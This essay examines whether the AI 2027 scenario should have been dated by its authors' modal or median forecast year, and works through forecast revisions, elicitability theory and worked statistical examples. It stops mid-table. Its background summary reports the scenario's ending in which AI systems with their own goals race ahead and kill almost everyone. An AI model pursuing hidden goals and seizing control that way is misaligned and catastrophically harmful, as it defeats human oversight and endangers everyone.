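# Mode or median: choosing the year in which a forecast scenario is set

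## Background: how AI 2027 was given its date

A forecast scenario is a detailed, dated story of one way the future could go. Its writers usually don't know when the main event will happen, but a story needs a date, so they pick a year and write as if they knew. They could pick the year they think most likely, or the date by which they think the event has an even chance of having happened. For some kinds of event, those dates are several years apart, and a reader can't tell from the title alone which one the writers chose.

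*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a prominent recent forecast scenario, begins in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. Early in 2027 the systems come close to doing all of the company's coding. Over the rest of that year they speed up the development of their successors, and the scenario moves from automated coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) in about twelve months. The scenario has two endings. In the one the authors found more plausible, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, and in 2030 AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control.

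Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was AI 2027's lead author. In the August 2026 AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, a competitive forecaster, said that he, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen worked on the project full-time. Romeo Dean worked part-time on the computing power and security forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025.

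In a note added to the front page of *AI 2027* in November 2025, the authors called 2027 their most likely year for the events of the story at the time of publication and put their even-odds dates somewhat later.

### Milestones, modes and medians

A *milestone* is a defined event whose date someone forecasts. The two that matter most for AI 2027 are the *superhuman coder*, an AI that does all of a leading company's coding work better than its best engineers, and artificial general intelligence (AGI). People use "AGI" in many senses, but the AI Futures Project now takes it to mean *TED-AI* ("Top-Expert-Dominating AI"), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The *scenario year* is the year in which a story places its main event, regardless of how likely its authors think that date is.

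A careful forecaster gives a milestone a *distribution*, a probability for every possible arrival date, including "never". Distributions about AI tend to be very wide, and the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that anyone planning around AI should take that width seriously. His *Broad Timelines* (2026) divides Kokotajlo's distribution for transformative AI into American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for all later terms combined.

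Getting a single date from a spread like that requires choosing a summary statistic. The *mode*, or modal year, is the single year with the highest probability. The *median* is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having happened. The following table uses invented numbers for an invented milestone.

| Year from now | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
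|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 18% |
| 3 | 17% | 35% |
| 4 | 12% | 47% |
| 5 | 9% | 56% |
| 6 | 7% | 63% |
| 7 | 5% | 68% |
| 8 | 4% | 72% |
| 9 | 3% | 75% |
| 10 | 3% | 78% |
| 11 to 20 | 12% in all | 90% |
| Later, or never | 10% | |

Year 3 is the mode because its 17% probability is the highest of any year. The median is year 5, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. A forecaster with these beliefs could truthfully answer "three years" or "five years" to slightly different questions. Even though year 3 is the most likely year, the chance that the milestone doesn't arrive then is about five in six, and the chance that it arrives later or never is nearly two in three.

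The two dates differ because AI forecasts are right-skewed, with a long tail of late years that are each unlikely but together hold a good part of the probability. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader of its blog that one reason for the tail is that growth in computing power and research staff slows the further ahead the forecast runs. If the milestone doesn't come fairly soon, the remaining probability is spread thinly over many years.

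*Percentiles* extend the idea of the median. The 10th percentile is the date by which the milestone has a 10% chance of having arrived, the 90th is the date by which it has a 90% chance, and the span between them is the 80% interval. In the table, this interval runs from year 2 to the end of year 20. Real intervals can be far wider. According to a commenter under *Broad Timelines*, the AI Futures Project's 80% intervals for superintelligence were 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for Lifland.

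### Why the story happens in 2027

When the team began its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. The figure comes from a record of past forecasts that Lifland compiled for the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The median had not changed since December 2022, but the odds Kokotajlo gave in 2018 imply a median of about 2070. The record is a little rough because Lifland counts every forecast in it as an AGI median, including some about related events, such as a "point of no return" or the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs.

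The scenario year was originally Kokotajlo's median. According to Lifland on AXRP, Kokotajlo's reasoning at that stage was largely intuitive. To him, AI systems already seemed very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and the main job left was to train them on such tasks. Lifland wrote most of the first draft, with a little help from Kokotajlo. Lifland's own median for AGI was then 2038, eleven years after the events he was describing.

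The team's method then made the date hard to change. Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, finishing each period before starting the following one. They scrapped the story and started over many times. They also made numerical forecasts on separate questions, which influenced the text to very different degrees. Dean's forecasts of computing power came early and went almost directly into the story, where the team could later adjust a figure without changing much else. The forecasts of when the milestones would arrive came late. Lifland told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and that these forecasts served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

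The quantitative model published alongside AI 2027 did not directly produce the scenario's date, though readers will naturally assume it did. Kokotajlo has said that his early median drew partly on a crude version of what became one of the published models, so the date and the modelling were not wholly independent.

In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. He attributed this mainly to an argument called "benchmarks and gaps" that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. Their method estimates when AI will master a set of test tasks, then adds time for the gaps between those tests and real work. Kokotajlo suspected that slowing gains from larger initial training runs had also shaped his intuitions.

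The draft was close to finished, and the team had to decide whether to redo it. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave two reasons for leaving it alone: 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, and it "would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo later wrote that the team considered moving everything back by about a year but decided that this would take a lot of extra time without changing any of the story's implications. He added that they would have rewritten it if the modelling had persuaded them that 2027 was no longer plausible.

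The team first chose 2027 as a median, and did not decide in 2024 that scenarios should be set in the modal year. They described 2027 as the mode only later. That description was accurate for Kokotajlo's distribution in April 2025, and it gave them a reason to keep the date.

One of Kokotajlo's co-authors explained in the comments under *Broad Timelines* that AI 2027 was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, not an average of the team's forecasts, because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. The others thought 2027 was plausible enough that they were happy to help, and they had few strong disagreements with him in general. The co-author added that, on reflection, it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between Kokotajlo's forecast and his colleagues', but that the idea had hardly come up at the time.

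The finished scenario also uses a mode for the date when takeoff begins and something closer to a median for its speed after that. *AI 2027* describes the pace of progress during 2027, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that outdoes all humans at everything, as roughly its authors' median guess. They thought progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what kind of claim the team had been making with the scenario, Lifland answered that on the most important points they had tried to write down what they thought most likely. For the date, he said, "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

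### What the authors believed in April 2025

The AI Futures Project has published the medians of two of the five authors in some detail. The next table gives their forecasts at the time of publication, along with the output of both variants of the timelines model that accompanied the scenario.

| Forecast | Milestone | Mode | Median | Chance of arrival by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 | 2028 | below 50% |
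| Lifland | AGI | 2027 or close to it | 2031 | below 50% |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | | 2030 | below 50% |
| Timelines model, earlier variant | Superhuman coder | | 2027 | 50% or more |
| Timelines model, later variant | Superhuman coder | | 2028 | below 50% |

The last column follows from the medians. Someone whose median is 2028 or later must think the milestone has less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, but the median doesn't determine how much less. A median of 2031, for example, is consistent with either a 12% or a 35% chance.

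Lifland's entry for the mode is vague because his own description is vague. He told AXRP that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the modal year, for AI to automate more or less all human work. His mode may therefore have been slightly different from Kokotajlo's. The difference hardly matters, because these distributions are so flat that the probabilities of the top few years may differ by a percentage point or two.

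The superhuman coder and AGI are easy to confuse because both arrive in 2027 in the story. The November 2025 note on the front page applies the modal year to AGI, but a team member, replying to a reader elsewhere, defined it as the most likely year for the superhuman coder. A forecaster could well have a mode of 2027 for the superhuman coder and 2028 for AGI. Lifland got his median for AGI by adding a year to his median for the superhuman coder.

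Lifland's forecast for the superhuman coder also illustrates what the project calls an all-things-considered forecast, which is the forecaster's final judgement after adjusting a model's output. The two variants of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030, two or three years later. He allowed for the chance that the model contained mistakes, had a poor overall framework or left out important factors, and he gave some weight to other methods, most of which pointed to later dates.

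### How the forecasts have moved since

Both men have revised their forecasts several times, sometimes to earlier dates and sometimes to later ones. The medians below are for AGI in the sense of TED-AI, subject to the reservation above about Kokotajlo's older statements. The figures up to January 2026 come from the record that the AI Futures Project published that month.

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
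|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

While the team was writing, Lifland's forecast moved seven years earlier and Kokotajlo's moved one year later, narrowing the gap between them from eleven years to three by publication. Lifland attributes his shift partly to early versions of the timelines model, which gave shorter timelines than he had expected, and partly to AI systems' scores on a test of research engineering.

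Both medians moved later after publication. Lifland's moved to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the timelines model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. It then moved to 2035 as results came in from a new model the team was building. By November, Kokotajlo was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In January 2026, several newspapers compared the old modal year with the new medians, which made the change look bigger than it was.

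The forecasts then moved earlier in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. The update uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is similar to the superhuman coder but somewhat easier to reach, so the new dates are not directly comparable with the old ones. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The last row of the table applies that shift to the January figures.

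In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again and that it was somewhat more confident in them. The team had added two ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo found it striking that these and the older method gave him basically the same answer. Brendan Halstead, a newer member of the team, published his first forecast alongside the other two, giving a 60% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

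That update also changed the question a little. The authors noticed that some of them had been forecasting what would actually happen, and others what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. They have now settled on the second, so their dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A long government pause would not prove such a forecast wrong. Comparisons between the April 2025 medians and the latest ones need some care because of this change and the change of milestone.

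At the same time, the team judged that real progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It estimated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo estimated early 2028 at 60%. So sixteen months after publication, 2027 was still a plausible year for the coding milestone, even though both men's medians for TED-AI were years later.

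The table also suggests that setting a story at the median is difficult in practice, because the median can move while the story is being written. AI 2027 took more than a year to write, and Kokotajlo's median moved by a year in that time. In the year after publication, it moved by about two and a half years in one direction and then about a year and a half back. Lifland's median has been even less steady. A team that sets its story at a median when it starts writing should expect the median to have moved by publication, and should decide in advance how large a gap between the median and the story's date would make it start again.

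### The question

The plainest statement of the disagreement came in the discussion under Ord's March 2026 essay. One commenter liked the essay's advice about thinking in distributions but didn't see how to pass it on to friends who aren't statistically minded. He asked in passing why AI 2027 was not called "AI 2031" if its author had his 50% point at around 2031.

That was Kokotajlo's median in early 2026, not the one he held when the scenario came out. Ord pointed the commenter to the project's record of past forecasts. The commenter then gave the correct medians for April 2025, which were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, and argued that the scenario should therefore have been set in 2029 or 2030. Choosing the most likely year, the commenter wrote under *Broad Timelines*, still felt a bit disingenuous to him.

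The co-author who had explained the single-author rule replied that choosing the mode felt fine "as long as it's between roughly 15th and 85th percentiles" and the authors are transparent about it. Under this 15-to-85 rule, the modal year must not lie too far out in either tail of the distribution, and readers must be able to find out that the scenario year is a mode. The rule does not require the scenario year to be near the median, and it does not specify whose percentiles count when the authors disagree, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did by three years.

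The commenter was not really persuaded, because he cared less about whether the choice seemed fine to forecasters than about how it would look to everyone else. He argued that even 2030 sounds like science fiction to the general public, and that once 2027 has passed uneventfully, many people will decide that the authors are always wrong and miss the point of the scenario. He thought a date between 2028 and 2030 would have stayed relevant for longer. The co-author agreed that a decision about communication should depend on its likely effects. Another participant in the thread thought the effects could favor an early date, since someone who thinks a serious danger could arrive much sooner than people expect might have good reason to warn them, even while putting the chance of it coming that early below 50%.

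## What the mode, the median and the mean say about an arrival date

Both sides in that discussion accepted the same medians for Kokotajlo and Lifland but disagreed about which year to set a scenario in, given such beliefs. Statisticians make such questions precise by assigning a penalty to every wrong guess. A *scoring function* S(x, y) gives the penalty for naming date x when the event happens at date y. The best guess is the x with the smallest average penalty, weighting each possible y by its probability.

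### Three penalties and their best guesses

Tilmann Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, worked out which guess is best under each of the common penalties. When the penalty is the size of the error in years, the best guess is the median. Moving a guess one day later reduces the error by a day if the event comes after the guess and increases it by a day if the event comes before. Moving later therefore lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies after the guess, which is true until the guess reaches the median.

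When the penalty is the square of the error, the best guess is the mean, the probability-weighted average date. A ten-year miss then carries a hundred times the penalty of a one-year miss, so late dates make the best guess later even when they are unlikely.

The mode is the best guess when every wrong year carries the same penalty. If an event has a 40% chance of coming in year 1, 30% in year 2 and 30% in year 3, someone who only wants to name the right year should guess year 1. When the penalty is one unit for each year of error, year 2 is the better guess, because its average penalty is 0.7 units, compared with 0.9 for year 1.

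People who ask for a forecast usually don't specify a penalty for errors. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who complained that surveys ask forecasters for their "best prediction" without defining "best", so some may report means and others medians or modes. He shows how serious this problem can be with a simulated asset whose daily value is usually small and occasionally very large. One forecaster, the "statistician", knows how the values are generated and always gives the true mean. The other two have no skill: the "optimist" forecasts 5 every day and the "pessimist" 0.05.

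Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had by far the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. The statistician gave the mean, which minimizes expected squared error but not expected absolute error when the values are so right-skewed that their median is less than half their mean. A fourth forecaster with the same knowledge, who gave the median instead, reduced the average absolute error to 0.86.

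Arrival dates for AI have the same kind of skew. Critics use the wrong penalty for error when they judge a modal year by how far off it turns out to be, and so do authors who defend a median by its chance of being the right year.

### A worked example

A *lognormal* distribution is a convenient stand-in for a forecaster's beliefs about a wait. The logarithm of the wait follows the familiar bell curve, so the wait itself can never be negative but can be very long. Two numbers fix the whole distribution: the median wait m, and a spread σ, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The formulas are:

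- mode = m·exp(−σ²)
- median = m
- mean = m·exp(σ²/2)
- chance of arrival by the mode = Φ(−σ)

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z.

The first formula comes from finding where the probability density is highest. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the density at time t is −ln t − (ln(t/m))²/(2σ²). The second term is largest at the median, but the first decreases with t, which moves the peak earlier, to where ln(t/m) = −σ². On the logarithmic scale that point is σ standard deviations below the median, so the chance of arrival by then is Φ(−σ) for any m.

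Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 has a median wait of six years and a spread of 0.8. The numbers are invented, although the median is close to Lifland's median for AGI when AI 2027 came out. The table shows how each of the three guesses does under each penalty. The last column is the square root of the average squared error, so it is in years.

| Guess | Wait | Date | Chance of arrival by then | Chance of arrival within six months of the guess | Average error | Root of average squared error |
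|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 3.2 years | March 2028 | 21% | 11% | 5.5 years | 9.3 years |
| Median | 6.0 years | January 2031 | 50% | 8% | 4.8 years | 8.1 years |
| Mean | 8.3 years | April 2033 | 66% | 6% | 5.1 years | 7.8 years |

The mode, the median and the mean each do best under a different penalty for error, but their advantages are small compared with the errors themselves. The mode has the best chance of being right to within six months, though that chance is only 11%, compared with 8% for the median, and its average error is about nine months larger than the median's.

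Small changes in the probabilities can also move the mode to a different year. Counting by calendar year, this forecaster gives 11.3% to 2028, 10.8% to 2027 and 10.4% to 2029. Hardly anyone can state their beliefs about AI to within half a percentage point, so this forecaster could sincerely call any of the three years the mode. This imprecision is less of a problem for the median, because a small change in the probabilities moves it only slightly. Shifting one percentage point from after January 2031 to before it would move the median about six weeks earlier.

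Changing the spread while keeping the median fixed has a stranger effect.

| Spread σ | Mode | Median | Mean | Chance of arrival by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.1 years | 6 years | 6.5 years | 34% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 years | 6 years | 8.3 years | 21% |
| 1.2 | 1.4 years | 6 years | 12.3 years | 12% |

The mode moves earlier as a forecaster becomes less certain. Someone who reads more about AI, concludes that nobody knows very much about its timing and widens their distribution in both directions will end up with an earlier most likely year, even if they don't expect faster progress. A shift in a forecaster's modal year from 2030 to 2028 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they now expect progress to be faster.

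### Why a modal date is hard to score

Gneiting calls a scoring function *strictly consistent* for a statistic if forecasters can get the lowest average penalty only by reporting that statistic of their true beliefs. A statistic is *elicitable* if such a scoring function exists. The mean is elicitable through squared error, the median through absolute error, and every other percentile through penalties that are larger for misses in one direction than in the other. When he wrote the paper, Gneiting did not know whether the mode of a continuous quantity was elicitable.

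*The mode functional is not elicitable* (Heinrich, 2014) concludes that no scoring rule can reliably reward forecasters for reporting the true mode. A distribution can have a tall peak so narrow that it contains almost no probability. However many outcomes a judge observes, none of them may fall near the peak, so the judge can't reward the forecaster who knew where it was.

Real forecasts rarely contain spikes like that, and Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, acknowledge that this makes the practical relevance of the original result questionable. They therefore proved a stronger result, which covers smooth distributions with a single peak. If a suitable scoring function existed, a forecaster whose probability is almost flat from 2027 to 2035, with a barely visible rise at 2028, would have to receive a lower average penalty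 for answering "2028" than for answering "2033". If the rise were at 2033 instead, the order would have to reverse. As the rise shrinks, both distributions approach the same flat one, so in the limit the two answers must receive exactly the same average penalty.

The same reasoning applies to every period that contains both dates. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler show that the penalty must therefore be the same whatever the forecaster says, which makes it useless as a score. Their argument relies on distributions that are nearly flat around the peak, as forecasts of AI arrival dates tend to be.

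Some statistics that no single score can elicit can still be elicited indirectly. No single score elicits a variance, for example, but a judge can elicit the average and the average of the squares, then calculate the variance from those. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, showed that the mode cannot be elicited this way, at least not through any finite list of ordinary statistics.

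AI 2027, however, names a year, and a year is a category. With a limited number of categories, a narrow peak no longer causes a problem, because the mode depends on the total probability of each year. A penalty of one for the wrong year and zero for the right one is strictly consistent for the modal year, meaning that only naming the most likely year minimizes the expected penalty. So it is meaningful to ask Kokotajlo for his most likely year, and under this penalty he would have a reason to answer honestly.

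But the most probable category is the best choice for all beliefs only if every mistake carries the same penalty, as Gneiting (2017) proved in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* With two categories, the proof is short. If one mistake carries a larger penalty than the other, a forecaster should sometimes name the less probable category to avoid risking the larger penalty. Gneiting then extends the result to three or more categories.

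For arrival years, equal penalties would mean that a forecast of 2027 is just as bad if the milestone arrives in 2028 as if it arrives in 2060. Gneiting cites textbook authors who doubted that users of forecasts ever have penalties like this, and it's hard to think of a reader of AI 2027 who does. Most people would forgive a miss of one year but not a miss of thirty. AGI will also arrive at most once, so nobody will average penalties over many arrivals. The theory is still a useful check on what a named year means, because anyone who defends a year as the best single guess has some penalty in mind, whether or not they state it.

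One compromise is to count a guess as right if it falls within a fixed tolerance of the true date. The best guess is then the midpoint of the *modal interval*, the window twice as wide as the tolerance that holds the most probability. Dearborn and Frongillo note that this midpoint is elicitable. In the worked example, it is 3.2 years for a tolerance of six months either way, 3.7 for two years and 4.4 for three. A forecaster who wants to be about right should therefore name a date later than the mode, and the date gets later as the tolerance widens.

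The tolerance can also be proportional. Gneiting reports that Henderson, Jones and Stare suggested most people would accept a prediction of two months to live as reasonably accurate if the patient died between about one and four months later. By this standard, a guess is right if it is within a factor of two. The best guess in the worked example is then the median, which has a 61% chance of being right, compared with 48% for the mode.

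### What moves the mode

The most likely period for an arrival depends on how the forecaster divides time. The forecaster in the worked example has a modal year of 2028. With two-year periods starting in 2025, the most likely period is 2027–28. If the periods start in 2026, it is 2028–29. By calendar decade, the forecaster gives 41% to what was left of the 2020s and 46% to the 2030s, and so could truthfully say both that AGI is most likely to arrive in 2028 and that it is most likely to arrive in the 2030s.

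The same is true of Kokotajlo's own forecast. In early 2026, his most likely year was 2028, which falls almost entirely in the current American presidential term. But when Ord divided the same distribution by term, the next term was more likely than the current one. This is partly because the current term had less than three years left. The same pattern appears even with two full four-year periods in the worked example, though, where 2025–28 gets 31% and 2029–32 gets 33%.

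The mode depends on the scale of the time axis as well as the width of the distribution. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling of the wait takes up the same distance. Equal steps along the axis therefore cover more years as the wait grows, which raises the later part of the curve. In the worked example, the chance of a wait between one and two years is 7%, between two and four years 22%, between four and eight years 33%, and between eight and sixteen years 25%. Plotted this way, the curve peaks at the median, six years.

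The median falls at six years whichever axis is used, because changing the axis doesn't change which outcomes come earlier. Gneiting describes this as a general property of percentiles under any rescaling that preserves order. The mode can shift, so two people with identical beliefs about AI could report different modes if one thinks in years and the other in, say, doublings of computing power.

The modal year's special status comes partly from dividing time into calendar years. That doesn't make it arbitrary in practice, since everyone uses calendar years and a reader who hears "most likely year" knows which periods the forecaster was comparing.

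The mode can be much earlier than the median and the mean when the yearly risk is constant. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in each year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it arrives in the first year is 10%, in the second 9% (10% of the remaining 90%), and in the third 8.1%. It keeps falling after that, so the mode is the first year. The cumulative chance reaches 47% after six years and 52% after seven, so the median is the seventh year. The mean is the tenth.

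If the first year passes without the event, the forecaster's beliefs about the future are unchanged, and the most likely year is again the coming one. This forecaster could correctly name the coming year as the mode every January for decades. With a yearly chance of 1% instead of 10%, the mode would still be the first year, but the median would be in the sixty-ninth. The mode here gives no information about how soon to expect the event. In AGI forecasts, the probability rises before it falls, so the mode carries some information, but it carries little for a forecaster who thinks the yearly chance will stay nearly level for a long time.

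### When the milestone may never arrive

A forecaster should usually assign some probability to "never". Humanity might ban the technology, destroy itself first, or find that the milestone as defined is impossible. This creates a serious problem for the mean and smaller ones for the median and the mode.

If a 10% chance of "never" is added to the worked example and the other probabilities are scaled down to make room, the median moves from January 2031 to September 2031. The mean no longer gives a date, because any positive chance of an infinite wait makes the average wait infinite. Replacing "never" with some very long wait doesn't help much, since the mean then depends on the wait chosen. If "never" counts as 100 years, the mean is about 17 years, and if it counts as 1,000 years, the mean is about 107.

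A forecaster can get a mean date by averaging only the cases in which the milestone arrives, but then has to state the chance of "never" separately, and readers have to remember to combine the two. This is one good reason people who forecast AI rarely give means, and why the argument about AI 2027 has focused on modes and medians. The median is still a date as long as the chance of "never" is below 50%.

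The mode has a subtler problem, because "never" is also a possible answer. With a 10% chance of "never", 2028 is still barely ahead at a little over 10%. If the forecaster raises "never" to 11%, it becomes more probable than any single year. The forecaster can still reasonably call 2028 the "modal year", meaning the most likely of the years, but it is no longer the most likely outcome.

### Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026

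Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI, which Ord examined in *Broad Timelines*, is a real case with most of these features. It peaks in 2028, and on Ord's reading Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. That figure probably runs to the end of 2028, since Kokotajlo gave 28% for the whole presidential term, which ends in January 2029. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, or from about one year away to about twenty-five.

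A lognormal with Kokotajlo's 80% interval, one to twenty-five years, would have a median of five years, close to his. But it would peak after about one year, in early 2027, with roughly a 10% chance of arrival by then. His curve rises later and more steeply. So two forecasters could agree on the median and both ends of the 80% interval and still have modes a year or more apart. For the same reason, the lognormal formulas are not a reliable way to work out Kokotajlo's mode from his other numbers.

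Ord asked what number could sum up this curve. Its only real feature is the peak, but Kokotajlo thinks the milestone probably won't have arrived by then. Ord thinks the median is often a better number to give, but here it falls at an unremarkable point on the slope, and a listener told "four years" would take it to mean something like "between 3 and 5 years". That range is far too narrow. Counted from early 2026, it falls entirely within the next presidential term, to which Kokotajlo gave 35%, so he must have given the range less than that.

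Ord imagines that a smart policymaker, after hearing the whole distribution explained, would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. It could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that range. Ord admits that "no idea" understates the information in the distribution, but he still thinks it a much better summary than "4 years". He would describe his own distribution the same way, with its median of 2038 and 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. His forecast is for AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

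Ord also suspects that giving single numbers makes people seem to disagree when they don't. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Both statements are true on Ord's own distribution. The first refers to an early possibility that would matter enormously, and the second to where more of the probability lies. In the same way, one forecaster's mode and median can be mistaken for the views of two people.

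In Ord's experience, most people interpret a named year as the moment when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, though academics may hope the public will interpret it as a median. Neither the mode nor the median suits that use, because the complaint would be premature nearly three times in four at Kokotajlo's mode and about half the time at his median. A date after which complaints were fair would have to be a much later percentile, chosen by weighing the harm of being early against the harm of being late.

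I think this is a strong argument against using a single number to plan or to report a forecast, but a weaker one against giving a scenario a date.

A scenario has to be set in some year, and Ord's objections apply to the median as well as the mode, so they don't determine which of the two to use.

### Two different things called the median

When a forecast comes from a model, "median" can refer to two different dates. Modellers usually don't know the right value for each input, so they run a *Monte Carlo simulation*: they give every input a range and run the model thousands of times, drawing new values each time. The median of the resulting arrival dates is a median in the ordinary sense. But modellers can also run the model once, with every input set to its median. The AI Futures Project reports the result of this single run separately, as the "arrival date with median parameters", and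 warns that the two dates can differ significantly.

Setting every input to its median may not produce the median arrival date. Suppose a milestone needs both enough computing power and a particular research breakthrough, and each has an independent median wait of five years. With both inputs at their medians, the model gives an arrival date five years away. But in the simulation, each requirement is ready within five years in half of the runs, so both are ready in only a quarter of them. If each wait is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.8, the median simulated date is nearly eight years away. Adding up several uncertain steps can produce a similar gap.

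The forecaster's own estimate may differ from either date. In January 2026 Lifland's own median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than his model's output. His median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, and so made progress after the coding milestone too slow.

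The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with the new model's date at median parameters that month. The project's website was using Lifland's parameters by default at the time, but the articles implied that the resulting date was Kokotajlo's view. They were therefore comparing the most likely year in Kokotajlo's forecast with a single run of a model using Lifland's inputs, and reporting the difference as a change of mind. The project has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default.

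## Why a story built from the likeliest steps ends early

A forecaster who calls a scenario "modal" may mean that its main event happens in the most likely year. The word can also mean that the writers built the story by repeatedly choosing the most likely next step. A story built this way can reach its main event well before the most likely year.

The two meanings got mixed up in an online discussion in autumn 2025 about how AI 2027's early predictions were holding up. One participant found the scenario annoying to evaluate because, he thought, its authors kept saying it was faster than their mode. One of the authors replied that they had called it faster than their median, and that most of the team's modes had been around 2027 or 2028. Another commenter objected to the word "mode", having heard Kokotajlo explain it as repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next. The commenter pointed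 out that adding up steps chosen this way would systematically underestimate the mode of the total.

The author answered that he had only meant the most likely year for the superhuman coder. This clarified his claim, but the objection still applies to the step-by-step method, which the team used to some extent. He said they had combined choosing what intuitively felt most likely at each point with keeping the whole trajectory plausible. If they had always chosen the mode, he said, the result would have been unlike what they expected, because the real world contains many surprises.

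### Adding up four steps

Suppose that a milestone needs four steps, one after another, and that a forecaster assigns the length of each step the same *gamma distribution*, with shape 2 and scale one year. This is the distribution of the total time for two tasks in a row, if each takes a year on average and always has the same chance of finishing in the coming week, however long it has already run. The chance that a step takes at most t years is 1 − (1 + t)·exp(−t). The probability density of its length is t·exp(−t), which is highest at one year.

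If the steps are independent, their total also follows a gamma distribution, with shape 8 and the same scale. Its density, proportional to t⁷·exp(−t), is highest at seven years. The table compares the true figures for the total with what a writer gets by adding up the steps.

| Statistic | One step | Sum over the four steps | True figure for the total | Chance that the total is no longer than the sum |
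|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1 year | 4 years | 7 years | 5% |
| Median | 1.68 years | 6.7 years | 7.67 years | 36% |
| Mean | 2 years | 8 years | 8 years | 55% |

A writer who gives every step its most likely length will put the milestone four years away, although the most likely total is seven. That date is at the 5th percentile, far too early for the 15-to-85 rule.

The story ends early because the distribution of each step's length is skewed toward longer times. A step's most likely length is one year, but it has a 74% chance of taking longer. It can't finish more than a year early, but it has a 20% chance of finishing more than two years late. The total comes out at four years only if the steps that finish early make up for all the time lost on the others.

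Adding medians causes a milder version of the same error. Only means add up exactly, and they do so even when the steps are not independent. A forecaster who gives any step some chance of never finishing can't add means, though, because that step has no finite mean.

A reader of AI 2027's timelines model added up the median times that three sets of forecasters had estimated for AI to cross each gap in the "benchmarks and gaps" method. The totals for the three sets were between 30 and 75 months, measured as work at a human pace without help from AI. If these times are right-skewed and at least partly independent, the median total should be longer than those sums. The published dates in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) don't have this problem, because they come from a simulation that adds up the gaps separately in each run.

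Real steps are unlikely to be fully independent. A shortage of computing power, for example, would slow down most AI research at once. If all four steps in the example always took the same time as each other, the total would be four times the length of one step. The chance of finishing within four years would then equal the chance of finishing a single step within one year, which is 26%, and four years would be the correct mode. The commenter who raised the objection allowed for an exception like this, but it requires the steps to be perfectly correlated. With moderate correlation, the chance would probably be between 5% and 26%.

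The size of the error also depends on how many steps the writer divides the story into. The next table divides the work into different numbers of equal, independent steps while keeping the forecaster's beliefs about the total time the same, with a mode of seven years.

| Number of steps | Most likely length of each step | Sum of those lengths | Chance that the total is no longer than the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
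| 1 | 7 years | 7 years | 40% |
| 2 | 3 years | 6 years | 26% |
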